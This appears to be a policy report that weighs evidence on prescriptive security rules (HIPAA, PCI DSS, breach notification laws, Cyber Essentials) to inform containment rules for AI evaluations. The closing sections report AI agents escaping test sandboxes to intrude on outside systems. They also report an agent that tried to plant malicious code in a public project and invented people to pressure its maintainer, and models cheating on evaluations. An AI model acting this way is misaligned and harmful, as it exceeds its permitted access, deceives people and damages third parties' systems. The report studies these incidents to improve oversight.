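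Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu (2024), in *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*, compared breaches in states whose own health data rules go beyond HIPAA with breaches in states that rely on HIPAA alone, before and after the 2013 changes. They found no significant difference (p = 0.50). But the federal changes took effect in both groups of states at once, so the comparison would have found no difference even if they had prevented the same proportion of breaches everywhere.

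Subramanian and colleagues' outcome measure, the number of people affected, is also a poor guide to how often breaches happen. In Ignatovski's data the typical breach affected 3,790 people, but a few enormous breaches raised the average to 96,461. One very large breach at an insurer can therefore hide an improvement at hundreds of hospitals. Subramanian and colleagues report no significant reduction in breach rates, but their figures can't establish that.

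Ignatovski's figures also show how much the threat changed while the rule stayed in place. In 2010, theft made up 68 per cent of reported breaches and hacking 4 per cent. By 2024, hacking had reached 81 per cent and theft had fallen below 2 per cent. The older hospital studies therefore largely cover a period when many breaches began with a stolen laptop or box of paper files. A programme that prevented those thefts might do nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping a sandbox.

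### Surveys of the payment card standard

Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies require any firm that handles card data to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It lists specific controls, such as installing firewalls, encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, and replacing default passwords. PCI DSS is the rule in this group most like the containment list that some American legislators want, and the evidence for it is the weakest in the group.

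In 2011 the security company Imperva and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 670 information security practitioners. *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* (Eddy, 2011) reports that 64 per cent of compliant organisations had suffered no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38 per cent of non-compliant organisations. It also reports that 63 per cent of compliant organisations had suffered at most one breach of any kind, compared with 22 per cent of non-compliant organisations.

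Those gaps are large, but respondents reported both their own organisation's compliance and its breaches, and Imperva sells data security products. Organisations that meet a demanding standard probably have bigger budgets and better staff than those that do not. By 2011, two-thirds of the sample had achieved substantial compliance and only 16 per cent had made no progress, so the organisations that lagged behind were an unusual group. A firm can also lose its compliant status because of a breach, which would make the compliant group look safer whether or not the controls worked.

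In the survey, 88 per cent of practitioners did not agree that compliance had a positive effect on the number of breaches at their organisation, and only 39 per cent named better data security as one of the standard's benefits to the business. They may have underrated the controls, because nobody sees the breaches that controls prevent. But they had installed the controls themselves and knew what else their employers had been doing about security at the time.

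## Whether making breaches costly lowered breach rates

Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 American states and the District of Columbia passed breach notification laws, which require organisations to tell people about breaches of their personal data. These laws are the closest thing to a large trial of outcome-based rules, because they make a breach public and expensive but prescribe almost nothing about how a firm should protect its data. They may have made some large firms a little more careful. The evidence is mixed on whether breaches became rarer, and no study shows a large fall across the economy.

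### How the laws are meant to work

A firm that loses a million customers' records has to write to those customers, answer their calls and often pay to protect them from identity theft. Some customers may sue or leave. A firm that expects these costs has a reason to prevent the breach, much as it would if it were liable for the harm.

However, Paul Vaaler and Brad Greenwood explain in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* that states usually fine firms for failing to notify, and that where the laws let people sue, they can sue over late notice. A firm could have a breach every month, report each one promptly and owe no fine under these laws, and a firm that never notices its breaches has nothing to report. Thaw found that the laws also worked partly like prescriptive rules, because many states exempt encrypted data.

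The victims also differ. A data breach mainly hurts a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The organisations that AI agents attacked in 2026 were not customers of the firms responsible, so they could not do this.

### Two studies of the same laws

Vaaler and Greenwood used records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects breach reports from government agencies and the news. They counted the breaches and the stolen records in each state in each year from 2005 to 2019, which gave them 765 observations. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare states that had just passed a law with the rest. They found that the laws had no significant effect on the number or size of breaches, whether caused by hackers or by the firms' own employees.

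*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) applied the same general method to the same laws but followed individual firms. It found a significant fall in breaches after the laws took effect, especially at firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data or had more digital assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives who specialised in IT and to fix IT weaknesses in their internal controls.

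Vaaler and Greenwood's figures do not support a claim as strong as their description of the results as "precisely estimated nulls", which means that the true effects must be close to zero. The ranges in this table follow from their published coefficients and standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a law | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 4% fewer | 24% fewer to 21% more |
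| Number of breaches, where people can sue | 12% more | 42% fewer to 119% more |
| Records stolen | 16% more | 71% fewer to 4.6 times as many |
| Identity thefts, 2005–2010 | 5% fewer | 9% fewer to 1% fewer |
| Identity thefts, 2005–2019 | 3% fewer | 8% fewer to 2% more |

Vaaler and Greenwood's claim of precision depends on treating any effect below 36 per cent of a standard deviation as too small to matter. For the number of breaches, that threshold is 6.75 a year in each state, more than half the average state's total. For stolen records, a law that prevented 80 per cent of the losses would fall below the threshold. They also compare the 6.75 breaches directly with a coefficient of −0.039, but they used Poisson regression, which normally gives coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so this one means about 4 per cent fewer breaches. Their data would be consistent with a law that prevented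 one breach in five.

### Why the two results might differ

The standard method can mislead because states passed their laws at different times. Suppose one state passes a law in 2005 and another in 2010. The method uses the first state as a comparison for the second, even though the first already has a law. If the first state's law is still reducing breaches, the second state's law can look ineffective even if it works.

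Vaaler and Greenwood checked for this problem in the figures on stolen records. Comparisons with states that had not yet passed a law carried only about 15 per cent of the weight in their estimate. Those comparisons alone give a 78 per cent drop in stolen records, but they are such a small part of the data that the figure could easily be due to chance. A newer method designed for laws adopted at different times showed no clear fall. Neither check works with the regression they used for the number of breaches, so the problem could still affect that result.

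It is also hard to tell which laws applied to which firms, because each law depends on where a firm's customers live. An Alabama company with customers in California had to notify them from 2003, although Alabama passed no law until 2018. Alabama's law therefore changed little for that company, and a comparison between states would show little effect even if the first laws had worked well. The Clearinghouse data also begin in 2005, two years after California's law took effect and the same year that eleven other states' laws did, so they contain no earlier period for comparison.

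The studies also count different organisations. State totals include schools, clinics, public agencies and small shops. Kim and colleagues' evidence on executives and internal controls suggests that they studied mostly larger, listed companies. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019), a separate study that uses the Clearinghouse data, found that 91.6 per cent of breaches were at small and medium-sized businesses or local organisations. If the laws had cut breaches by 30 per cent at the remaining organisations and had no effect elsewhere, the total would have fallen by about 2.5 per cent, too small a change for Vaaler and Greenwood to have detected.

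Better reporting could also hide a fall in breaches, especially since fourteen states began publishing breach reports during the study period. Vaaler and Greenwood think it unlikely that extra reports offset a real fall, and they still found no effect when they excluded reports from state attorneys general or looked only at health breaches, whose records come largely from federal sources. But they mention a working paper that used the same database and found that the laws increased notifications.

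Kim and colleagues found fewer breaches at a time when firms had more reason to disclose them, so better reporting would have made the decline look smaller. Their finding would be misleading if firms responded to the laws by hiding breaches or looking for them less carefully, but the new executives and the repaired controls make that less likely to be the whole explanation.

The two results are therefore compatible. The laws could have reduced breaches at large companies with a lot to lose while barely changing the national total. To confirm this, researchers would need to match firms to laws by where their customers live, run both kinds of analysis on the same breaches, and find a measure of breaches that does not depend on firms reporting them.

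### Identity theft

Notification could also reduce harm without preventing any breaches, because people who know that a thief has their card number can cancel the card. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used data from the Federal Trade Commission and other sources and found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 per cent.

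Vaaler and Greenwood found nearly the same reduction, about 5 per cent, when they restricted their data to 2005–2010. Over the full fifteen years, the estimate fell to 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest it fell because criminals had become more sophisticated and had found online markets for stolen identities. But the range for the longer period still includes a 5 per cent reduction, so the benefit may have continued.

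The provisions of each law may matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2024) uses identity theft reports since 2000 to study laws that differ in who must be told, who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before a firm has to notify. Vaaler and Greenwood describe a working paper by Kesari that used a similar method and found that some laws reduced identity theft and others appeared to increase it. An average across all states would hide such differences.

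### Software updates on web servers

If notification laws make firms more careful, firms should keep their software more up to date. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, checked this without relying on reported breaches. Web servers usually include their software version in the data they send to visitors, and the Internet Archive saves this information when it copies websites. Murciano-Goroff used these records to calculate the age of the server software at 213,810 American companies.

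The test of California's law, the country's first, used a much smaller group of roughly 14,000 to 15,000 companies. They ran Apache, a free web server that administrators had to update themselves, and had local customers. Examples include restaurants, florists and nursing homes. A florist in Ohio would rarely have customers in California, so this design largely avoids the problem of firms being subject to another state's law.

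After California passed its law, companies there ran software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. The average age was 19 months, so this was an improvement of 1.7 per cent, or up to 2.7 per cent under different assumptions about companies that hid their version number. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by roughly 7 to 8 per cent, which fits the idea that larger firms respond more. Users of Microsoft's server software showed no significant change, but their servers reported only major versions, so smaller updates would have been missed.

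Murciano-Goroff also found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicised hack, and interprets the coefficient of 0.17 as 18.5 per cent higher odds for each extra month of age. But the model uses the logarithm of age, so the coefficient means that doubling the age of software is associated with about 12 per cent higher odds. Software that was 1.7 per cent newer would then reduce the odds of a hack by only about 0.3 per cent, even if old software caused hacks and was not merely a sign of a careless firm. Companies may have improved in ways that a web server does not reveal, such as by encrypting their data, but the measured response is small for a law that was supposed to change how firms thought about security.

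### Harsher penalties and repeat breaches

Perhaps the laws did little because they did not make breaches expensive enough. Buckman and colleagues compared the provisions of different state laws by counting further breaches, up to 2016, at 4,622 organisations that had already had one. They report that repeat breaches fell by half, from 0.108 to 0.054 per organisation per year, in states that gave consumers a right to sue. Exemptions from the duty to notify had no clear effect.

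The 50 per cent figure is too high. The starting rate of 0.108 is the model's prediction for an organisation under none of the five provisions in the study. The organisations in the sample averaged 0.036 repeat breaches a year, so a typical one could not have had 0.054 fewer. The main model also does not account for changes over time that affected all organisations. When Buckman and colleagues added a simple time trend, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.039 and was only just statistically significant.

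Buckman and colleagues acknowledge that firms may conceal breaches. A firm that customers have already sued has a particular reason to hide the next one, and these data don't distinguish a concealed breach from one that never happened. Vaaler and Greenwood found no benefit from a right to sue, but the range for their estimate is too wide to confirm or contradict a large reduction in breaches. Buckman and colleagues' study makes it somewhat more plausible that legal costs deter breaches, but doesn't reliably show how much.

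### Whether customers punish a careless firm

In September 2014, the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement retailer. They had taken 56 million numbers over several months, apparently without the company noticing. If customers ever punish firms for poor security, they should have punished Home Depot.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, obtained the debit card sales that one large bank processed for 302 Home Depot stores over the 20 weeks around the disclosure of the company's breach. Every store belonged to the breached company, so none could serve as an ordinary comparison. They reasoned that angry customers would leave more readily if a rival was close by, so they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with the 114 stores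 farther away.

Sales at the two groups of stores moved together after the news, with an estimated difference of about zero that stayed close to zero when Hydari and colleagues changed the three-mile limit. But the standard error is large enough that sales near a Lowe's could have fallen by 16 per cent relative to the others. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise, and its range excludes a relative fall of more than about 5 per cent. The method would also miss customers who stayed away from both groups of stores equally.

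Other evidence suggests that customers react to a breach for a while. Hydari and colleagues describe an earlier study of a retailer that had a breach in only one of its several sales channels. Customers spent less through that channel but moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded. Investors react too. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that a company's market value fell significantly on the day it announced a breach. Later work that Vaaler and Greenwood cite found that such losses diminish over time.

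Home Depot warned investors about the costs of lawsuits and repairs but did not mention losing customers. According to Buckman and colleagues, the breaches at Home Depot and at Target, a retailer that criminals had attacked a year earlier, together cost the two companies more than $550 million. That is less than 1 per cent of Home Depot's sales in a single year. The criminals who attacked Target had used a version of the same malicious software, but the publicity did not lead Home Depot to protect itself in time. If disclosure deters firms at all, it probably does so more through legal and repair costs than through lost sales.

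### Reporting to regulators in Britain

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 require hospitals, water companies, transport operators and other essential services to report serious disruptions to a regulator for their sector. The public usually hears nothing, so any pressure to improve has to come from the regulator.

Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, made 22 freedom of information requests and found that 103 reports had been made in 2024, 30 of them about cybersecurity. From September 2023 to August 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre, which funded the research, dealt with 89 incidents it classed as significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks estimate that the regulations may be missing around two-thirds of serious incidents.

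The two figures measure different things, because the Centre also helps organisations outside the regulations, learns of incidents from other sources and uses its own definition of "significant". But the 30 reports cover fewer than 30 separate events, because five came from Scottish health boards affected by a breach at one supplier.

High thresholds probably explain part of the gap. A digital service has to report an outage if its users lose more than 750,000 hours of service in total. Damage to data, danger to the public or a large financial loss can also trigger the duty. In England's health sector, one threshold is potential clinical harm to more than 50 patients. The energy regulator received no reports in 2024.

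The government also learned less from the reports than it could have. Five of them concerned ransomware attacks on the English health system, but the health department had no record of how the attackers got in. Other regulators refused to describe the attacks. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would cover more companies, require a first report within 24 hours, and extend reporting to events that could have caused harm but did not. Ali and Hicks did not measure whether the regulations made attacks rarer, which would be difficult with so few reports.

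### What this means for AI incident reports

California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. The reports go to state officials, so these duties resemble the British regulations more than the breach notification laws. If officials keep the reports to themselves, customers and investors cannot react, and victims may never learn whom to sue.

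Publication alone would probably add little pressure from customers. Home Depot's customers lost their own card details, and most of them kept shopping there. A company that uses an AI model to write software loses nothing when the same model breaks into somebody else's computers during a test, so it has even less reason to leave. Legal claims look like a stronger deterrent, but victims can't make a claim over an intrusion they don't know about, and the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. A duty to notify the owner of any system a model enters would address this lack of awareness more directly than a duty to report to a state office.

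Which incidents must be reported matters as much as how soon. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and the British regulations leave out many incidents that the country's cybersecurity agency considers serious. A reporting duty for evaluation environments could cover any unauthorised action on an outside system, however small the damage. That would produce more reports, at least at first, even if labs were becoming more careful.

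When labs face consequences for reporting incidents, they also have a reason not to search their old test runs. Anthropic found its incidents through such a search. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring labs to search their records at fixed intervals, and by treating a lab that finds and reports its own incident more leniently than one whose victim finds the incident first.

A report that costs the lab nothing can still be useful, as long as it explains what went wrong. Bisogni (2016) examined 445 breach notifications from 2014 in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* and was concerned that firms were playing down the risk. A form for AI incidents could ask how the model got out, which credentials it used and how long staff took to notice. Only a few companies run these tests, and they use similar tools. If one lab reported that its package mirror had given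 agents a route to the internet, the others could check their own mirrors the same day.

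## Whether short lists of basic controls work: Cyber Essentials and insurance data

Most of the laws in the breach studies required organisations to run whole security programmes or to report their failures. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to a containment list for AI labs, because it certifies organisations that have five technical controls. The government says that certified organisations make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Differences between organisations that choose certification and those that don't could explain much of that gap, and the official accounts lack the data needed to tell how much.

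### The five controls and who needs them

The Cyber Essentials scheme grew out of investigations by the intelligence agency GCHQ into attacks on several large organisations. *Cyber Essentials*, a 2025 brochure from the National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the attackers were capable but their techniques were "far from cutting edge", and that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks. Industry groups suggested many additions, but officials kept to the original five, partly because each extra control would have made certification harder and more expensive.

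| Control | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Expose only secure and necessary network services to the internet |
| Secure configuration | Set up computers to reduce vulnerabilities and run only the services they need |
| User access control | Give accounts only to authorised people, with access only to what their work requires |
| Malware protection | Stop known malware and untrusted software from doing damage or reaching data |
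| Security updates | Fix known flaws when a fix is available, normally within 14 days |

At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself through an online questionnaire, a board member signs off the answers, and a licensed certification body reviews them. Only 1.1 per cent of applicants fail. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, requires the same five controls, but an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer with both certificates, found during its Plus assessment that some things "weren't quite right". Both certificates last a year.

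No general law requires Cyber Essentials certification. Since 2014, central government has required it from suppliers on certain contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or some IT products and services. Private companies can require it too. St James's Place, a large pensions and life company, asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate.

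Some large organisations have legitimate reasons for not using a particular control on the list, so the NCSC has been trying out a route called Pathways, in which they show that other measures give the same protection against common attacks. This in effect adds an outcome-based exception to a prescriptive scheme, and AI labs would probably ask for one as well.

### Where the 92 per cent figure comes from

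The reported reduction in insurance claims has risen quickly. NCSC (2022) said certified small and medium-sized businesses were 60 per cent less likely to need to claim on cyber insurance, a number that The Stack traces to underwriters' data. The NCSC gave 80 per cent in its 2023 review. In September 2024, IASME, the company that runs the scheme, published the 92 per cent figure in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited it in a speech that the UK government published the next month, and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

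Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, writes in the post *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the policy covers up to £25,000 and is open to British organisations with a turnover below £20 million that have certified their whole organisation. The figure therefore seems to describe mostly small organisations. It also doesn't separate those that assessed themselves from those that passed an independent test.

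The insurer's comparison group is less clear. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the research firm Pye Tait carried out for Britain's technology department (DSIT), describes the comparison group for the earlier 80 per cent figure as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The free policy requires a certificate, so the uncertified group presumably bought its cover. Firms that buy insurance may do so because they expect to need it, while firms that get a small policy free may forget about it or claim on a larger policy they already have. Some certified organisations told Pye Tait that they had higher cover elsewhere.

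Neither IASME's announcement nor the NCSC's accounts of the 92 per cent figure give the number of policies or claims, or mention adjusting for firms' size, sector or earlier caution. Size alone could make a big difference. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023), a review of 18 studies of security controls, cites an insurance industry study in which a firm's revenue was the best predictor of whether it would claim.

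The rise from 60 to 92 per cent is a reason for caution. It means certified organisations went from making 40 per cent as many claims as uncertified ones to making 8 per cent as many, a fivefold improvement in about two years. The NCSC reviews the detailed requirements every year, but the basic controls stayed the same. It seems more likely that the comparison group changed, or that the number of claims was small, than that the controls became five times as effective.

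### How much selection could explain

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 certified firms and 10,000 uncertified ones of the same size, and the certificate has no effect. Careful firms make 4 claims a year per 1,000 firms, and careless firms make 20. Careful firms are more likely to get certified.

| Invented figures | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Careless firms | 1,000 | 7,000 |
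| Claims by careful firms | 36 | 12 |
| Claims by careless firms | 20 | 140 |
| All claims | 56 | 152 |

The certified firms make 63 per cent fewer claims even though certification prevented none. For the gap to reach 92 per cent, certification would have to cut their claims from 56 to about 12, a reduction of 78 per cent. If the uncertified firms were also larger and claimed twice as often for that reason, selection alone would produce a gap of 82 per cent. Certification would then need to prevent only 57 per cent of the certified firms' claims for the gap to reach 92 per cent.

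For caution alone to explain the whole figure, careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often as careful ones, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. So the controls may well prevent a lot of claims, but the insurance data can't show whether they prevent 90 per cent of them or 50 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that certified organisations were more careful to begin with. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of eligible organisations, just over 31,000, held a certificate in February 2024. In DSIT's surveys, 26 per cent of organisations with a current or lapsed certificate also used ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, compared with 11 per cent of those that had never been certified.

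Selection can also make the controls look less effective than they are. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviewed medium and large businesses and high-income charities repeatedly. Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview gained all five controls by the second at 2.5 times the rate that they lost them. Among those with no incident, the two rates were nearly equal. Of the organisations with a harmful incident at the first interview, 57 per cent reported one at the second, compared with 16 per cent of the rest. Some organisations that adopt the controls are therefore unusually exposed to attack.

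Compulsory certification should reduce selection bias, since cautious and careless suppliers both have to comply. St James's Place reports about 80 per cent fewer security incidents after requiring its partners to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. This is probably the best sign that a mandatory list with outside testing can work. But the figure is a before-and-after comparison from one company, with no comparison group, and the company doesn't explain how it counted incidents.

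### What the 2024 evaluation measured

Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never been certified, and interviewed 33 of the certificate holders. It did not try to measure whether certification reduced successful attacks, because attacks on any one organisation may be rare and victims may not want to disclose them.

Most of the findings are opinions. For example, 82 per cent of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91 per cent said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack. But organisations without certificates were about as confident in their understanding of security. Pye Tait put this down to overconfidence among those organisations, which may be right, but certificate holders could be overconfident too. Among organisations that used the scheme to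 manage supplier risk, 8 per cent had noticed a reduction in incidents at their suppliers since they started doing so, 35 per cent had not, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to say.

Certificate holders also rated how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are accurate, certification changed little at most of these organisations. Pye Tait suggests that the organisations may already have been security-minded, or may overestimate what they would have done. Some had weaknesses they didn't know about. For example, one large business discovered through the scheme that it had 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life.

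The two groups were not closely comparable. For one group, certification bodies passed the survey on to their customers, so nobody knows how many organisations received it. For the other, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 responses. Pye Tait weighted the results by size and nation but could not match the groups in more detail.

In a small group of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. ISO 27001 is mainly about how an organisation manages its risks, so a firm can apparently meet this demanding standard and still lack basic protections. A lab that relies on a well-argued containment plan instead of a list of controls could have similar gaps.

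The stronger numbers in the evaluation come from technical exercises by Jose Such and colleagues. In 2015 they found that the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. In a 2019 study, they found that the controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of the 137 vulnerabilities relevant to the businesses they considered, and partly mitigated another 29 per cent.

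Woods and Seymour argue that protection in practice would be well below the combined 98.5 per cent. The 2019 exercise assumed that firms install updates promptly, but many do not. It also drew vulnerabilities at random, while attackers choose the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. Only about 5 per cent of vulnerabilities are ever exploited, and a control that blocks most vulnerabilities could still miss several of the exploited ones.

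### Which controls matter most

Woods and Seymour tried to rank controls by how well they work against real attacks on organisations. Of the 18 studies they reviewed, eleven came from industry and seven from universities. The studies measured different things, from infected computers to insurance claims, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

Attack surface management came first. An organisation's attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, and the organisation can reduce it by closing unused network ports, switching off unneeded services and simplifying its systems. Speed of installing security updates came second. Cyber Essentials has requirements close to both.

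The insurance broker Marsh made the most direct comparison of other common controls by matching firms' answers to a questionnaire with their claims. In this table, a ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to make a claim as firms with it. The last column is calculated from the ratios.

| Control | Ratio | Fewer firms claiming among those with the control |
|---|---|---|
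| Hardening (reducing the attack surface) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring individual computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

Multi-factor authentication had the lowest ratio of the eleven controls that Marsh tested, yet it was still associated with about 31 per cent fewer firms claiming. All eleven controls may be at least that useful, but firms' general caution could also have improved the result for each one, because careful firms would tend to answer yes to most of the questions and Marsh examined each control separately.

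Another study in the review shows how this can happen. Of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication, 69 per cent paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. A login check does not restore locked files, and Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with multi-factor authentication were better run and so better able to recover. Backups made no difference to whether victims paid, but victims that said they could recover paid less often.

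Results for individual accounts are much stronger. A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of account compromise by 99 per cent. Some of that benefit may be lost across a whole organisation, because staff leave certain accounts or services unprotected. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers.

A survey of Israeli firms comes closest to testing a short list as a package. It covered six easy measures, including strong passwords, prompt updates, encryption and multi-factor authentication. With all six in place, 42 per cent of firms reported an attack in the past year, instead of 80 per cent. The difference is large, but about half the size of the one in the Cyber Essentials insurance data. The survey relied on firms' own reports of their controls and attacks.

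Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one. In one insurer's data, firms were three times as likely to make a claim if they had exposed devices from a particular maker of virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect from outside. A rule requiring only a VPN would have counted those firms as compliant.

In the abstract, Woods and Seymour go further and write that mandates for specific controls "are unlikely to result in risk reduction". Their review doesn't establish this, because it selected studies that compare controls with outcomes and did not set out to compare firms with and without a mandate. In the conclusion, they report only that they found no evidence to support such mandates. A mandate can also cover implementation, for example by setting a deadline for updates and having an assessor check a sample of machines,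 as Cyber Essentials Plus does.

Woods and Seymour warn, however, that requiring firms to fix every flaw within a set number of days would waste effort on the 95 per cent that nobody exploits. They prefer measures such as the American government's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, which firms can use to decide what to fix first.

One of the two authors worked for an insurer and the other was affiliated with one, though they declared no conflict of interest. They acknowledge that industry data may be biased, but find it reassuring that the best-performing measures are routine work for IT staff rather than products. This makes a bias towards products less likely. It is weaker evidence against bias in their preference for risk-based decisions over mandates, since judging each firm's risk is an insurer's business.

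### Opportunistic attackers and a model under test

Cyber Essentials is designed to protect against attackers on the internet who use publicly known tools. The NCSC compares such attacks to a thief trying a front door to see if it is unlocked. A thief who finds it locked can try the next house, so even an imperfect lock helps. DSIT says the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks.

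Controls tend to work less well against an attacker with a specific target. A study of Google accounts cited in Woods and Seymour's review found that login checks on a user's own device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing but 76 per cent of targeted ones, so targeted attacks were four times as likely to get through.

A model in a hacking test is more like a targeted attacker than an opportunistic one, because it has only one environment to attack and may have hours to look for a way out. In the 2019 exercise by Such and colleagues, the controls left about two of the 137 vulnerabilities completely open and about 40 only partly fixed. An attacker who tried one vulnerability at random would have little chance of picking a completely open one, but an agent that worked through them all would find both, along with any flaw that was not on the list.

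Some of the five controls would also need redesigning. Office firewalls mainly block unwanted incoming connections, while a test environment needs controls on outgoing ones. Malware protection stops untrusted software from running, but a sandbox exists to run untrusted code. Access control carries over much better, because an agent can misuse an account with too many permissions just as an intruder can.

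The scheme's history is a reason to take basic controls seriously, though. The capable attackers GCHQ investigated still used ordinary techniques, presumably because those were enough. A capable model may also take an easy route if one exists, and OpenAI's shared credential and internet-connected package mirror were ordinary weaknesses. A short list of controls could close such routes even if it could not contain a model that can find new ones.

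Reducing the attack surface may be easier in a test environment than in an office. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. A hosting company can't remove those addresses without giving up customers, but a lab can often remove a network connection from a test and lose only convenience. The exception is when internet access is part of what the evaluators want to study, as in AISI's tests.

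## What the containment failures of 2026 show about required controls

The breach studies cover hospitals, banks and small firms, none of which deliberately lets an AI agent practise hacking on its own computers. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI are more direct evidence about environments built for that purpose. Judging by the organisations' own accounts, a required list of controls would clearly have helped Anthropic and partly helped AISI. It could also have helped OpenAI, by banning the indirect connection that the agents used or forcing the company to stop its tests after earlier warnings.

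| | Controls in place | What was missing or failed | Requirement most likely to have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests meant to run without internet access | An outside company's environment had an open connection | Test the connection before every run |
| AISI | Virtual machines, general security monitoring | Limits on internet use, live monitoring, an up-to-date risk judgement | Allow only listed services and listed actions |
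| OpenAI | Containers, network restrictions, security monitoring | The package mirror gave an indirect route out, and tests went on after warnings | Ban indirect routes, and halt tests after signs of an escape |

### Anthropic's open connection

In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, a misconfigured environment at an outside testing company left an internet connection open, and models used it to break into other organisations' systems.

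Before each run, a script could have tried to contact an outside server and cancelled the run if the server responded. A rule requiring this check would very probably have prevented the intrusions, however capable the models were, because the evaluation environments were already connected to the outside before the runs began.

A rule that only banned internet access might have changed nothing, because Anthropic already intended these tests to have none. The earliest incident dates from April, about three months before the company found it. An inspector who visited once a year could easily have missed the fault. If one run in 100 had an open connection and the inspector tested 50 runs at random, the chance of finding at least one open connection would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. An automatic check before every run would find every open connection, as long as it covered every route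 out of the test environment.

### AISI's decision to allow internet access

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break through that barrier. But the agents had open access to the internet, and in ten runs they took 19 actions there that went beyond the task.

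In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's review of its own tests found an intrusion in about one run in 23,500. The two rates cover different models and tasks, and AISI counted milder actions as well as intrusions. Even so, the gap is so large that open internet access probably contributed to it.

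A complete ban on internet access would have prevented all 19 actions but made the evaluations less realistic, so a legislator might instead allow access whenever the tester could justify it. AISI had a justification, which it had accepted for earlier models and not revisited in time, even though on 21 July, four days before the first action, it had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A rule that let AISI rely on its old judgement would have changed nothing, but a rule that required a new approval for each new model might have helped.

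Another possible rule would let agents reach only listed services. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so requiring them everywhere would have added little work. The rule would have blocked the file-transfer site through which the agent sent messages to real people, and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But the list might well have included GitHub, the code-sharing platform where the agent submitted its malicious code, because GitHub also hosts many of the tools that agents need. The rule would therefore also have had to limit what agents could do on listed services.

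Live monitoring would probably have limited the incident without preventing it. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. Monitoring built for the evaluation might have detected it up to three days earlier, but only if it could distinguish an agent creating a GitHub account for a permitted purpose from one inventing a false identity.

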